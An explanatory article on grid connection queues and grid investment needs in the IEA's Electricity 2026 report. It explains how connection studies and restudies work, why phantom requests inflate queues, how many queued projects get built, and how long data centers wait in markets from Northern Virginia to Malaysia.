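# Grid connection queues and the grid investment gap in the IEA's Electricity 2026 report

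## What is a grid connection queue, and what did the IEA find?

A grid connection queue is the list of projects that have asked to connect to an electricity grid and are waiting for a study, a connection offer or the construction work they need. It includes wind farms, solar farms, gas plants and batteries that would feed power into the grid, as well as data centers and factories that would draw power from it. The queue is usually managed by the system operator, which runs the grid, studies connection requests and keeps supply and demand in balance. A new power plant or data center can change the flow of electricity on lines and transformers far from its site, so engineers have to find out which of them would overload before a large project can connect.

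*Electricity 2026*, published by the International Energy Agency (IEA) on February 6, 2026, estimates how much is waiting in grid connection queues worldwide. It is the latest edition of the IEA's annual report on electricity systems and markets. Its forecasts run five years ahead, to 2030, compared with three years in the previous edition, and it has special chapters on grids and flexibility. The IEA is an intergovernmental organization based in Paris, with 32 member countries, including the United States, Japan and Germany, and 13 association countries, including China and India.

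The executive summary of the IEA's *Electricity 2026*, *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*, reports that more than 2,500 gigawatts (GW) of projects "remain stalled in grid connection queues worldwide". These include renewables, storage and large loads, which are single customers with very high power demand, such as data centers. Renewables and batteries make up most of the total. The report also finds that meeting the forecast demand would require annual grid investment to rise by roughly 50% by 2030, from $400 billion today. That would bring yearly spending on transmission and distribution networks, excluding power plants, to about $600 billion. Keisuke Sadamori, the agency's director of energy markets and security, repeated the 50% figure in the launch announcement, the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* (2026).

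The 2,500 GW figure describes current queues, although these change from month to month and the IEA calls its queue data indicative. The 50% figure describes what networks would need if demand grows as the IEA expects, and slower growth would require less.

Projects apply for grid connections faster than the lines they need are built, because grids take longer to build than the projects do and investment in grids has lagged far behind investment in generation. According to the grids chapter of *Electricity 2026*, new grid infrastructure takes 5 to 15 years to plan, permit and complete, compared with 1 to 3 years for a data center and 1 to 5 years for a solar or wind project.

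### The demand forecast

The IEA expects world electricity demand to grow by an average of 3.6% a year from 2026 to 2030, up from 2.8% a year over the past decade. The report's demand chapter, *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*, projects that consumption will rise from 28,200 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 to 33,600 TWh in 2030. That is an increase of about 1,100 TWh a year, compared with 700 TWh a year over the past decade. Industry, electric vehicles, air conditioning and data centers contribute to the growth. China accounts for nearly half of the increase, and its extra demand over the five years roughly equals the European Union's current electricity consumption.

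The agency has since stood by its forecast. *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), the IEA's summary of its mid-year update, projects that demand will grow by 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027, even though war in the Middle East has disrupted gas shipments and raised generation costs in many regions. The update also puts 2025 consumption at 28,600 TWh, 400 TWh above the February figure, so calculating growth from one edition's starting point and the other's end point will give the wrong result.

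Data centers' share of the growth in electricity demand varies widely by place. The IEA expects US demand to rise by more than 420 TWh in five years and attributes about half of that, or some 210 TWh, to data centers. The share is far smaller worldwide. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that data centers' electricity use will rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030. That increase of 465 TWh is just under 9% of the 5,400 TWh of total growth in *Electricity 2026*, and data centers would still use only about 3% of the world's electricity in 2030. The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) gave a similar share of world growth, about one-tenth, with around 5% in emerging and developing economies and more than 20% in advanced ones.

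World averages are a poor guide to queues, though, because queues form around particular substations and lines. Nearly half of US data center capacity is in five regional clusters, according to the IEA. Spare grid capacity in one region doesn't help an applicant in another unless a line with room for more power connects the two.

### Power, energy and the limits of a grid

System operators measure queues in gigawatts (GW), a unit of power, which is the rate at which electricity flows at a given moment. Energy is the amount that flows over a period, measured in gigawatt-hours (GWh) or terawatt-hours (TWh), where 1 TWh is 1,000 GWh. A data center that draws 1 GW continuously uses 1 GWh every hour and 8.76 TWh in a year. A 1 GW solar farm produces far less than that in a year because it gets near full output only around midday in good weather.

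German network operators received 9,710 requests to connect batteries at medium voltage or above in 2024. The IEA gives the batteries' combined size as around 400 GW of power and 661 GWh of storage capacity, so together they could run at full output for about an hour and 40 minutes.

Power is the right unit for a queue because a line or transformer overheats when too much power flows through it at one time, whatever the total over the year. But comparing the 2,500 GW of waiting projects with the 1,100 TWh of yearly demand growth doesn't show whether the projects would cover that growth, because the 2,500 GW is a sum of maximum flows, some into the grid and some out of it, while the 1,100 TWh is an amount of consumption.

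Electricity reaches customers over two kinds of network. Transmission lines carry power over long distances at high voltage. Transformers at substations then lower the voltage, and distribution lines carry the power through towns and streets. Large wind farms and the biggest data centers usually connect to the transmission grid, while smaller solar farms and most businesses usually connect to the distribution grid. The two grids often have separate operators and queues, but a project on a distribution line may still have to wait for work on the transmission line that feeds it.

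Engineers size both networks for peak demand, the most power that customers draw at one time. In India the peak rose from 162 GW in 2017 to 250 GW in 2024, and in recent years it has come during long summer heat waves, when people need cooling most. The IEA points out that the grid has substantial unused capacity in many hours outside the peak.

Some of that room is left on purpose. Under the N-1 rule, the grid must keep working if any single line, transformer or plant fails. N stands for all the equipment in service, and the 1 is the piece that fails. Suppose two lines feed a city district and each can carry 500 megawatts (MW), or half a gigawatt. Together they could deliver 1,000 MW, but if one tripped, the other would immediately have to carry the whole load. The operator therefore lets the district draw only about 500 MW. A developer looking at the two half-loaded lines sees 500 MW going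 to waste, but the operator can't offer that capacity to new customers.

The capacity left after such checks is the hosting capacity, which is the amount of new generation, storage or load, in GW, that a grid can safely take before it needs upgrades. How many users this capacity can serve depends partly on their contracts. A firm connection gives its user the right to draw or inject power up to a fixed limit at any time under normal conditions, and most connection agreements have historically been firm. A data center with a firm connection of 200 MW is entitled to draw all of it on the hottest afternoon of the year, so the grid operator has to plan for 200 MW even while half the server halls are empty. This is a problem because data centers fill up with servers gradually and, as the IEA notes, often start with oversized grid connections.

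A user with a non-firm connection accepts limits at certain times. When lines become congested, the operator orders curtailment, a cut in a generator's output or a customer's consumption, and normally curtails non-firm users before firm ones. Non-firm users typically get no compensation for the cut, but they may get an earlier connection date or lower charges. The IEA estimates that such agreements, together with technology that lets existing lines carry more power, could make room for 1,200 to 1,600 GW of the projects now waiting to connect.

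### One request, from application to energization

Procedures differ by country, but the US procedure is well documented and follows the usual sequence of steps. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between US states, adopted a standard procedure in 2003 for generators larger than 20 MW. FERC's *Improvements to Generator Interconnection Procedures and Agreements* (2022), a proposal to reform it, describes how the procedure worked and where it failed.

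Suppose a developer wants to build a 200 MW solar farm. Its application to the grid operator includes documents on the site, technical data on the plant, the planned start date for commercial operation, and a refundable deposit of $10,000. Once the application is complete, the operator gives it a queue position based on the date and time it came in, and studies applications in that order. An early position can save the developer money, because early applicants can use whatever capacity is free, while later ones may have to pay for new equipment.

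The developer and the operator then meet to discuss possible connection points, and the studies begin. The 2003 procedure includes a feasibility study, a system impact study and a facilities study. The power-flow study is central to these. Engineers add the solar farm and the projects ahead of it in the queue to a computer model of the grid, then calculate the flow on each line and transformer under demanding conditions. To apply the N-1 rule, they repeat the calculation with one element removed at a time. They list every element that exceeds its limit. They also check whether a short circuit near the plant would produce more current than the circuit breakers can interrupt, and whether the system stays stable after a disturbance.

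The operator uses the list to draw up a set of upgrades with a price. Some of the equipment serves only the solar farm, such as the line from its site to the substation. The rest, which FERC calls network upgrades, is at or beyond the point where that line meets the grid, and might include a bigger transformer or heavier wires on a line in the next county. The operator estimates the developer's share of the cost and sends a report with a draft agreement. Neighboring grids may also need upgrades because the new power flows across company borders. FERC found that studies of those effects sometimes arrived so late that they caused further delays.

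If the developer can bear the cost, the two sides negotiate and sign an agreement. The transmission company then builds the network upgrades while the solar farm is under construction, although in some circumstances the developer may build the upgrades itself. The last step is energization, when crews test the equipment and close the connection, and the plant begins to deliver power.

The three studies were supposed to take at most 315 days in total (45, then 90, then up to 180). But operators only had to make "reasonable efforts" to meet those deadlines, and by 2022 FERC had never found that an operator fell short of that standard. Of the 2,179 studies that operators completed in 2022, 68% were late, according to FERC's *explainer interconnection final rule*. Operators reported a nationwide shortage of engineers qualified to do the studies. In the parts of the country with data, projects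 built between 2011 and 2021 had spent an average of about 3.7 years in the queue, compared with 2.1 years for those built between 2000 and 2010. The studies account for only part of that time.

### Where a large load's path differs

FERC's procedure covers generators. A data center in the United States generally applies to the utility that will supply it. The rules vary from place to place, as does the size at which a customer counts as a large load. Separate procedures for large loads are fairly new. The IEA's examples include a reliability-based limit on grid access in Alberta, Canada, and a faster route at the Southwest Power Pool, a system operator in the central United States, for large loads that accept a flexible connection or come paired with generation.

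Data centers and generators go through much the same sequence of application, study, upgrades, agreement and works, but the operator studies different things. For a generator, the operator must check that surplus power can leave the area, which may be hardest around noon on a mild, sunny day, when local customers use little. For a data center, the operator must check that enough power can get in, which is likely to be hardest at peak demand. The operator must also check whether the region has enough power plants to serve the data center, a question that does not arise with a new power plant.

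Batteries fall into both categories because they draw power and later return it. Developers complained to FERC that some operators' studies assumed batteries would charge during peak load, which battery owners have good reason to avoid, and that this assumption led to unnecessary upgrades.

Data centers are also hard to plan for because their eventual peak demand is often uncertain for years, whereas a solar farm's maximum output is known. Those built for AI can strain the grid as well, because their demand changes quickly. The IEA describes repeated swings in server load of more than 50% of rated capacity within a second. Either the grid operator has to account for these swings in its stability analysis, or the data center has to smooth them with its own batteries.

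### How one withdrawal leads to a restudy

A first-come, first-served queue is vulnerable to withdrawals because each project's study relies on assumptions about the projects ahead of it. The hypothetical example below shows what happens when one project leaves.

Suppose a substation has 300 MW of spare capacity after the N-1 check, and three 200 MW projects, A, B and C, apply to connect in that order. A fits and leaves 100 MW, which is too little for B or C. An upgrade with room for both costs $80 million, which they split at $40 million each, or $200 per kilowatt of capacity.

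Then B withdraws, perhaps because its developer found no buyer for the power. C still needs 200 MW and the substation still has only 100 MW, so C now faces the whole $80 million bill, or $400 per kilowatt. C's study is also out of date, because the engineers included B's 200 MW in their model. A smaller upgrade might now be enough, though quite possibly not, because transformers come in standard sizes. The engineers would have to run the model again to find out.

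C's bill can change even if B stays, as the table shows.

| Who withdraws | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $40 million | $40 million |
| B | – | $80 million |
| A | $0 | $80 million |
| A and B | – | $0 |

If A leaves, B can use A's space without an upgrade, and C must pay for the upgrade alone. If A and B both leave, C connects for free. C's connection could therefore cost nothing, $40 million or $80 million, depending on what two competitors decide, which gives its developer a good reason to stay in the queue and see who drops out. Cost rules vary, however. Where the first project over the limit pays for the whole upgrade, C would owe nothing at first, but $80 million if B left.

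If a fourth project, D, of the same size joins the queue and the operator studies the requests one at a time, taking 90 days for each, the results are due on day 90 for A, day 180 for B, day 270 for C and day 360 for D. B sees the shared bill on day 270 and withdraws. The operator then restudies C, which takes until day 360, so D's result slips to day 450. If C withdraws on day 360 because of its $80 million bill, D is next in line for the same upgrade and the same bill. B's withdrawal alone delays D's result by three months, though D's developer had no part in it. Operators can save time by studying several projects at once, but they still have to assume in each study that the projects ahead will be built, so a withdrawal still invalidates the study.

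When a project withdraws, costs shift to projects further back in the queue. Some of those projects then become unviable and withdraw too, which requires more studies. FERC calls this "cascading re-studies and withdrawals". Matthew Nelson, a member of a federal-state task force on transmission, compared it to shopping for a recipe without knowing the prices, learning at the register that the ingredients cost too much, and going home to start again with another recipe.

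The old rules also made withdrawals likely. Developers could learn what a connection would cost at a given spot only by filing a request there, and filing was cheap. Deposits for the application and the three studies came to at least $170,000, and the studies often cost less than $500,000 in total, far less than an upgrade bill of $80 million. Developers therefore filed several requests and kept the best. An executive at the power company Exelon told FERC in 2016 that a new gas plant might hold four queue positions when the company meant to build only one, and said "that's not speculation, that's trying to get information". Whether or not the extra requests are speculation, they have the same effect on the projects behind them. Three of the four are phantom requests, meaning speculative or duplicate requests that are unlikely to be built, and each takes up a study and distorts the results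 of other studies until it is withdrawn.

In 2023, FERC changed the procedure with Order No. 2023, which requires operators to study requests in batches. It also requires larger deposits and penalizes some withdrawals. Projects in a batch share the cost of upgrades according to how much each contributes to the need for them. If a major project drops out, the operator may still have to study the rest of the batch again.

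## What is in the 2,500 GW, and how much of it will be built?

According to the IEA, the 2,500 GW includes at least 1,700 GW of wind, solar and other renewable projects (about two-thirds of the total), more than 600 GW of batteries and at least 150 GW of data centers (about 6%). The three figures add up to 2,450 GW, but each is a minimum. The IEA also mentions electric-vehicle chargers and large industrial customers waiting in congested regions, but gives no figure for them.

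The total leaves out gas-fired power plants, which wait in many of the same queues. In the United States alone, 253 GW of gas plants were waiting at the end of 2025, according to the 2026 edition of *Queued Up*, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's annual survey of US queues, which the American Public Power Association summarized in July.

### Why the gigawatts do not add up to one shortage

Most of the projects in the 2,500 GW would supply power, so the figure doesn't measure a global power shortage. Connecting all of them wouldn't require 2,500 GW of new grid capacity either, because flows in opposite directions partly cancel out.

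Suppose a solar farm, a battery and a data center, each of 100 MW, apply to connect at the same substation. They add 300 MW to the queue. The largest flow out through the substation would be 200 MW, on a sunny day with the battery discharging and the data center shut down. The largest flow in would also be 200 MW, at night, with the battery charging and the data center at full load. If the battery's owner agreed to charge only from surplus solar power and discharge only to supply the data center, neither flow could exceed 100 MW. The 300 MW of requests could therefore need either 100 or 200 MW of capacity, depending on the battery's contract.

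The flows cancel only if the projects are close together. If the data center is in another region, behind a line that is already full, it needs 100 MW of capacity there, however much the solar farm produces. A long queue of solar farms in rural Spain barely affects whether a data center can connect in Dublin.

### What "advanced-stage" leaves out

The IEA includes only advanced-stage projects in its total, leaving out early-stage projects and those it considers unlikely to materialize. The included projects are either late-stage or under review. The IEA says late-stage projects, which are far along in the connection process, have a high likelihood of completion, but it doesn't say this about projects under review.

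This filter makes a large difference. *Queued Up* counts every active US request for a power plant or battery, including gas plants and requests at any stage, so its total is not directly comparable with the IEA's 2,500 GW worldwide. According to the American Public Power Association, 2,061 GW of generation and storage was waiting in US queues at the end of 2025, but only 536 GW of this had a draft or signed connection agreement.

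Missing data also lowers the world total. The IEA's 2023 report *Modern, smart and expanded grids are essential for successful energy transitions* had queue data only for countries with half of the world's wind and solar capacity, and the agency still gives its totals as minimums. The 2,500 GW figure therefore undercounts the capacity that is waiting, but it overstates how much developers will build because some advanced-stage projects will fail.

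The IEA calls its figures indicative for 2025 because queues keep changing. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reports that developers withdrew 245 GW from US queues in the first half of 2026 and added 224 GW. S&P Global (2026) reports that California's active queue shrank from 363 GW in 2023 to 182 GW in 2026, after new rules required developers to show that their projects were still active.

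Counts of the same queue on the same date can differ too. Interconnection.fyi, a data company that helps Berkeley Lab compile *Queued Up*, counts roughly 1,971 GW in the US queue at the end of 2025. That is 90 GW less than the laboratory's figure, a difference equal to more than half the IEA's figure for data centers.

### Why earlier counts show no simple trend

The IEA put grid connection queues at 3,000 GW in 2023, 1,650 GW in mid-2025 and 2,500 GW in early 2026. These figures differ because they cover different things, not because the queue nearly halved and then grew by half.

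The 3,000 GW figure covered renewables at every stage, including 1,500 GW at an advanced stage. The 1,650 GW figure covered only advanced-stage renewables. It first appeared in the IEA's *Renewable capacity additions will continue increasing through 2030, led by solar PV*, where it describes the queues of July 2024 and includes a little hydropower. In June 2025, the Azerbaijani news agency Trend (2025) reported it from the IEA's *World Energy Investment* as a current figure for solar and wind. By October 2025 the IEA was using 1,700 GW, according to *Grid bottlenecks keeping 1700GW of renewables 'in the queue'* (Ross, 2025), which covered the launch of the IEA's annual renewables report. The 2,500 GW figure then added batteries and large loads.

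| Date of the data | Renewables, all stages | Renewables, advanced-stage | Batteries and data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3,000 GW | 1,500 GW | Not included |
| July 2024 | About 3% lower | 1,650 GW | Not included |
| 2025 | Not given | 1,700 GW | 600 GW and 150 GW |

Only the figures for advanced-stage renewables can be roughly compared over time. They rose by about 13% from 2023 to 2025, and some of that increase may come from better data.

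Even a reliable rise would be hard to interpret. From 2023 to July 2024, the capacity of early-stage projects fell by nearly 15% worldwide, with drops of 38% in the United States and 31% in Brazil, while the capacity under review or at a late stage rose by almost 8%. The IEA credits new rules that discourage speculative projects or let developers leave the queue without a penalty. The advanced-stage total also rises when operators finish their studies faster, which is good for the projects concerned.

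A queue can also shrink when few of its projects are built. The US queue fell from 2,273 GW to 1,971 GW during 2025. Developers added 481 GW of new projects and withdrew 733 GW, almost 15 times the 50 GW that left the queue because it began commercial operation.

### Why developers file requests they may not build

Power plant developers in the United States long filed extra requests as a cheap way to learn connection prices. Data center developers also file them because they compete on speed. Latitude Media's *Phantom data centers are flooding the load queue* reports that Flexential, a US data center company, sells its facilities two or three years in advance and often negotiates with several power providers at once to find out which request will succeed first. In Utility Dive, Patricia Taylor of the American Public Power Association describes developers as "shopping around both within your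 community and next door".

That makes sense for each company, but the same data center then appears in the plans of several utilities. Brian Savoy, chief financial officer of the US utility Duke Energy, wants the industry to prevent "double, triple and quadruple counting", according to the Large Public Power Council's *'Phantom' data centres muddy forecasts for US power needs*.

Duplicates can also arise when each company files only one request. The consultancy Oxford Economics gives an example in *Estimating Data Centre 'Phantom Demand'* (2025). A tenant asks for proposals for a 200 MW site, and three developers each apply for a connection as part of their bids. The queue grows by 600 MW, though the tenant wants only 200 MW. Limiting each developer to one request would not prevent this.

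Some requests are for real projects but are too large. Developers ask for enough capacity to cover their highest expected demand plus a buffer, and data centers also have redundant equipment to keep running when something fails. In Australia, operating data centers used on average only about 27% of their connection capacity in the year to June 2026, according to *Forecasting growing data centre demand* (2026) by the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs and plans the grid in the east and southeast of the country. The sites will use more of their capacity as they fill up, but AEMO expects even mature ones to use only about half, according to iTnews' *AEMO predicts seven-fold rise in data centre power use over next decade* (2026).

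### How many power plants and batteries get built

US power plants have the longest record. Of the capacity that developers requested from 2000 to 2020, 13% was running by the end of 2025 and 75% had withdrawn, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of *Queued Up*. The outcome of later requests isn't known yet. Batteries have done worse. The IEA reports that developers had built only 8% of the battery projects that applied from 2000 to 2019 by the end of 2024, although this is a share of projects and the 13% is a share of capacity. Projects that have signed a connection agreement also withdraw, at a rate of more than 40%.

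Some of the other 87% of capacity is still in the queue, and the rest was not necessarily phantom. A genuine project can fail because its developer can't secure land, permits, equipment, finance or a buyer for its power. Other developers withdraw when the operator's study comes back with a large bill for upgrades. Those withdrawals are a symptom of a shortage of grid capacity, so a low completion rate is poor evidence against a shortage.

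Interconnection.fyi's *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data (through EOY 2025)* (2026) links the wave of US withdrawals in the second half of 2025 partly to that year's federal tax law and partly to decision deadlines for very large study batches at two system operators in the central United States. Solar, wind and battery capacity in the queues fell by 16% to 19% over the year, while gas capacity rose by 86%.

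In Germany, network operators warn that many of the roughly 400 GW of battery requests they received in 2024 are phantom requests. Amprion, a transmission operator that has introduced a processing fee, reported that developers were no longer pursuing 65% of the battery projects in its queue. The 400 GW includes all requests, before any filtering. The IEA's chart of late-stage batteries shows less than 90 GW for each country, including Germany.

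The 13% US rate is probably too low for the 2,300 GW of renewables and batteries in the IEA's total, because it counts projects from the day they applied, while the IEA leaves out early-stage projects. The US rate for projects that have signed an agreement, which is below 60%, is probably too high, because many of the IEA's projects are still under review. If the rest of the world resembled the United States, which is a big assumption, developers would build roughly 300 GW to 1,400 GW. The range is wide, but it suggests that a large part of the IEA's total will never be built.

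### How many data center requests will become data centers

Data centers have no comparable record because most of their requests are too recent. The available figures are forecasts or snapshots, and three of them happen to be close to 20%.

The IEA concludes from data reported by utilities that only around 20% of data center connection requests in the United States are materializing in the short to medium term. Its chart of these requests covers nine companies and draws on press reports and the companies' earnings calls and investor presentations, so the evidence is largely what utilities say about their own customers. Power Magazine's *Phantom Data Centers Didn't Break the Power Grid* reports that Exelon expects 22% of its 65 GW pipeline through 2040 to materialize. Exelon is one of the nine companies, so its similar figure isn't independent support for the IEA's.

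The Australian estimate has a clearer method. Network companies reported 44 GW of data center requests to AEMO in the first half of 2025. Oxford Economics describes three filters that it and AEMO applied. First, AEMO asked the network companies which requests were credible, and they judged 14 GW unlikely to proceed. Next, AEMO applied its standard thresholds for large industrial customers, which consider how far the project and its connection have progressed and what evidence supports them. Finally, the analysts kept only one request where several developers seemed to have applied for the same project. This left 7.9 GW, or 18% of the original 44 GW.

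Even that is more than Australia is likely to need, according to Oxford Economics. In AEMO's central scenario, about 6 GW of new projects would be enough, and they would draw 2.8 GW on average once full. Amazon Web Services commissioned the briefing and, as a data center developer, has an interest in how operators judge competing requests. However, Oxford Economics had produced the underlying forecast for AEMO.

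In Brazil, data center requests passed 26 GW by November 2025, and the government's Energy Research Office told the press that 6 GW, or 23%, were under review or at a late stage. The 23% is a measure of progress at one date, not a forecast, and some of the other 20 GW may still advance.

Brazil's 6 GW also shows why applying the 20% rate to the IEA's 150 GW would be a mistake. The IEA defines advanced-stage projects as those "under review or at a late stage", so the 6 GW is the part of Brazil's queue that belongs in the 150 GW. Taking 20% of it would leave 1.2 GW and remove the same doubtful projects twice. Globally, the same mistake would reduce 150 GW to 30 GW. If anything, the rate should be used to estimate the unfiltered total, which would be about 750 GW if the 150 GW were the 20% of requests that passed the filter.

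Some of the 150 GW will still drop out. When AEMO checked its 2025 list a year later, it found that developers had canceled 36% of the projects, including more than 30% of those it had classed as committed, according to w.media's *AEMO* (2026). If 30% of the 150 GW were canceled too, 105 GW would remain. At half of their connection capacity, those data centers would use about 460 TWh a year, close to the 465 TWh growth in data centers' consumption that the IEA expects from 2025 to 2030. The match is partly coincidental, since new sites take years to fill and existing ones will also grow. But 30 GW of data centers would use only about 130 TWh, which would be hard to reconcile with the IEA's forecast.

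### Planning for too much or too little

If grid operators assume that every project requesting a connection will be built, they reserve capacity for projects that will never use it. A developer who is ready to build then has to wait, or pay for an upgrade that the area doesn't need. If the operator builds equipment for projects that never connect, other customers may have to pay for it.

A long list of canceled projects doesn't prove that the demand isn't there, either, because some of the requests may be duplicates. If a company files five requests for one data center and builds it at one of the sites, four of the requests fail, but the data center still needs all its power.

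Demand can rise even as developers cancel many projects, as happened in Australia in 2026. Developers canceled more than a third of the projects on AEMO's list, while the total that network companies reported grew from 38 GW to 67 GW. (The 38 GW is w.media's figure for the previous year; Oxford Economics had used 44 GW.) Data centers' actual consumption rose from 3.9 TWh to 5.1 TWh in a year. Oxford Economics' *Data Centres Energy Demand Outlook in Australia* (2026) raised the forecast for the year to June 2030 by 31%, and for the year to June 2036 by 47%, to about 34 TWh.

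AEMO also tested faster demand growth, assuming that data centers would use about 52 TWh in the year to June 2036 while generation, storage and transmission stayed unchanged. In New South Wales, which has most of the country's data centers, the share of demand the system could not meet rose from 2.24% to 5.58%. In Victoria it rose from 1.82% to 3.95%. The test shows the risk of failing to respond to higher demand, and is not a prediction that the investment won't come.

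Power lines take years longer to build than data centers, so waiting until a data center is certain to go ahead delays its connection. Building early is less risky where many data centers want to connect than at a single remote site, because another customer can take the capacity if the first one leaves.

Forecasters can avoid both mistakes by weighting each project by its chance of being completed. AEMO's 2025 forecast classed each proposed data center as likely or unlikely. For 2026, Oxford Economics gave each one a probability, based on how similar requests had fared over the past year, how many competing projects were nearby and whether the proposed timetable was realistic. The probabilities are still rough because they are based on only one year of changes.

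The forecast depends heavily on which requests it includes. AEMO's *Digital demand surge* (2026) reports that at the end of March 2026, only 11 large data centers, with a maximum demand of 5.4 GW, were in the formal connection process that AEMO tracks. The 67 GW that network companies reported for the August forecast is more than 12 times as much. A forecast based only on formal applications would miss projects that haven't reached that stage, while one that counted all 67 GW would include many phantom requests.

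Probabilities are also more useful for planning shared infrastructure than for planning equipment that serves a single customer. Ten requests of 200 MW, each with a 20% chance of completion, come to an expected 400 MW. That is a reasonable starting point for planning power plants and the main lines into a region, where one developer's withdrawal may be offset by another's success. But a substation for one of those sites will need to supply either 200 MW or nothing, so building it for the average of 40 MW would make it the wrong size in both cases. For such equipment, the operator has good reason to wait until the developer has made a firm financial commitment.

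## How long do data centers wait for a grid connection?

A large data center may wait about one year for a grid connection in Malaysia and more than ten in west London. Part of the difference comes from how people measure the wait. Some figures cover the time until the grid operator finishes its study, while others cover the time until the data center can draw all the power it asked for.

There is no reliable world average for how long data centers wait for a grid connection. The IEA describes data on planned data centers as patchy and connection queues as often convoluted. One commonly quoted US figure is for power plants. Their median wait rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023, according to Gillett (2026) in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*. Data centers go through a different procedure, so their wait may be shorter or longer.

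### What makes a data center hard to connect

The biggest data centers need as much power as a city, all at one point on the grid. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *IEA warns AI's $32 trillion infrastructure boom could strain power grids* that the IEA uses satellite images to track 93 giant AI sites, which could draw 50 GW in total, or about 540 MW each on average. According to Gillett, the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, a joint venture led by OpenAI and SoftBank, will need up to 1.2 GW, six times as much as the first phase of TSMC's chip factory in Arizona.

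A 540 MW data center needs all of its power at one substation within a few years. When a town's demand grows by that much, the growth takes many years and spreads over dozens of substations, which the operator can reinforce one at a time. Under the N-1 rule, the operator must also be able to deliver the full 540 MW to the data center after any single line or transformer fails.

Data centers' nearly constant demand makes the problem worse. Homes use the most power in the evening and offices in the daytime, so the two can share a line that couldn't carry both peaks at once. A data center draws power day and night, so it adds to the local peak whenever that occurs.

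Data centers also cluster, usually near cities, where they have customers and fast fiber-optic links. Of the 21 large AI data centers under construction in the United States, 19 are within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people, according to *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA (Kauf, 2026). Each new site in a cluster draws on lines that its neighbors already use. Many sites in a cluster can also disconnect from the grid at once. In July 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia caused data centers with a combined demand of about 1,500 MW to switch to their backup supplies almost simultaneously. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards, investigated because a sudden loss of demand can push up voltage and frequency across the grid. Operators now have to study how a whole cluster behaves in a fault.

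A data center is often finished before its grid connection is. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that two finished buildings in Santa Clara, California, each designed for 48 MW, were empty because the city's utility couldn't yet supply them with power. The utility expected to complete its grid upgrade in 2028.

A data center that already has a grid connection may have to apply again for a much bigger one if its owner replaces old servers with new ones. The power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA expects it to rise another fourfold by 2027. A single rack the size of a large refrigerator could then have the peak demand of 65 households.

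### The study, the agreement and full power

Suppose a developer applies for a 300 MW grid connection. The operator finishes its study after nine months, and the two sides sign an agreement nine months later. Three years after the application, a new substation can supply the first 60 MW, but the other 240 MW needs a transmission line that isn't ready until seven years after the application. The developer could truthfully describe the wait as nine months, 18 months, three years or seven years.

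A faster study shortens the wait for power only if later steps depend on it. If the utility can't order the line until it has finished the study, saving six months on the study brings full power six months closer. If the line is already under construction for other customers, the developer gets an earlier answer but still has to wait just as long for power.

A data center fills up gradually, so a partial supply of 60 MW in year three lets the developer open the first halls and start earning money. A developer offered nothing until year seven would probably go elsewhere.

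Dominion Energy, the main utility in Northern Virginia, divides the connection process into three contracts. A data center developer first authorizes Dominion to design the substation and other equipment, then authorizes construction, and then signs an agreement for electric service. Dominion reported about 40 GW of data center capacity across these three stages at the end of 2024 and about 47 GW in September 2025. Those totals include projects that have paid only for design work, so they don't show how much power Dominion has agreed to deliver.

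### Waits in six markets

The table shows waits announced by Dominion, EirGrid (Ireland's system operator), Dutch network operators, the Greater London Authority and Tenaga Nasional (Malaysia's main utility). The announcements date from 2022 to 2025, so newer applicants may face different waits.

| Market | Announced wait | Source and year |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Virginia | Up to 7 years for sites above 100 MW | Dominion, 2024 |
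| Texas | No dependable figure while the study process is changing | – |
| Dublin | No new data center connections before 2028 | EirGrid, 2022 |
| Netherlands | Until the mid-2030s in some congested areas | Network operators, 2025 |
| West London | Until 2035 for some large sites | Greater London Authority, 2022 |
| Malaysia | About 1 year on a special route | Tenaga Nasional, 2023 |

In Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, the main delay comes after the study. Dominion paused new connections in part of Loudoun County in July 2022 because the transmission lines into the area were nearing capacity, although the region had enough power plants. It resumed some connections within weeks, but full supply depended on new high-voltage lines. The seven-year figure covers a large site's entire wait for power, including the time to build the substation and any lines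 it needs.

Texas has a backlog of grid connection studies. ERCOT, which operates the grid for most of the state, had about 226 GW of large loads in its queue in November 2025, up from 63 GW at the end of 2024. Data centers made up nearly three-quarters of the 226 GW. The state's record peak demand is about 85 GW. Many of the requests are surely phantoms, and when they are withdrawn, studies have to be redone. ERCOT is therefore starting to study requests in groups, beginning with one called Batch Zero. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), a review of connection policies in 17 markets, finds no evidence yet that Batch Zero has helped.

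Data centers used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, according to the country's statistics office. Dublin's delay began in November 2021, when the energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, told network companies to consider whether a proposed data center was in a constrained area, and whether it could supply its own power or reduce its demand when asked. EirGrid then said that it didn't expect to connect new data centers in Dublin before 2028. An applicant in early 2022 was therefore waiting for a connection offer rather than for a particular line. In December 2025 the regulator adopted a new policy that allows connections again, on conditions. BloombergNEF expects the policy to encourage investment in gas plants, though data centers must also match 80% of their annual demand with additional renewable energy.

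In the Netherlands, data centers wait in the same queue as everyone else. More than 11,900 businesses were waiting for a connection in mid-2025, according to the network operators' association, Netbeheer Nederland. Large parts of the high-voltage grid are full at peak times, so a bakery that wants electric ovens can be held up by the same congested substation as a data center. The wait is mostly for physical capacity, so faster connection studies would do little to shorten it.

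West London became congested partly because data centers along the M4 motorway had reserved large amounts of capacity. The Greater London Authority's 2022 warning covered new housing as well as businesses in three boroughs, and network companies have since found ways to connect some smaller sites earlier. Nationally, the demand side of the queue grew from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025, according to the energy regulator Ofgem. About 140 proposed data centers account for 50 GW, which is 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. The IEA's 93 giant AI sites around the world could draw the same amount, so it is hard to believe that Britain alone will build as much.

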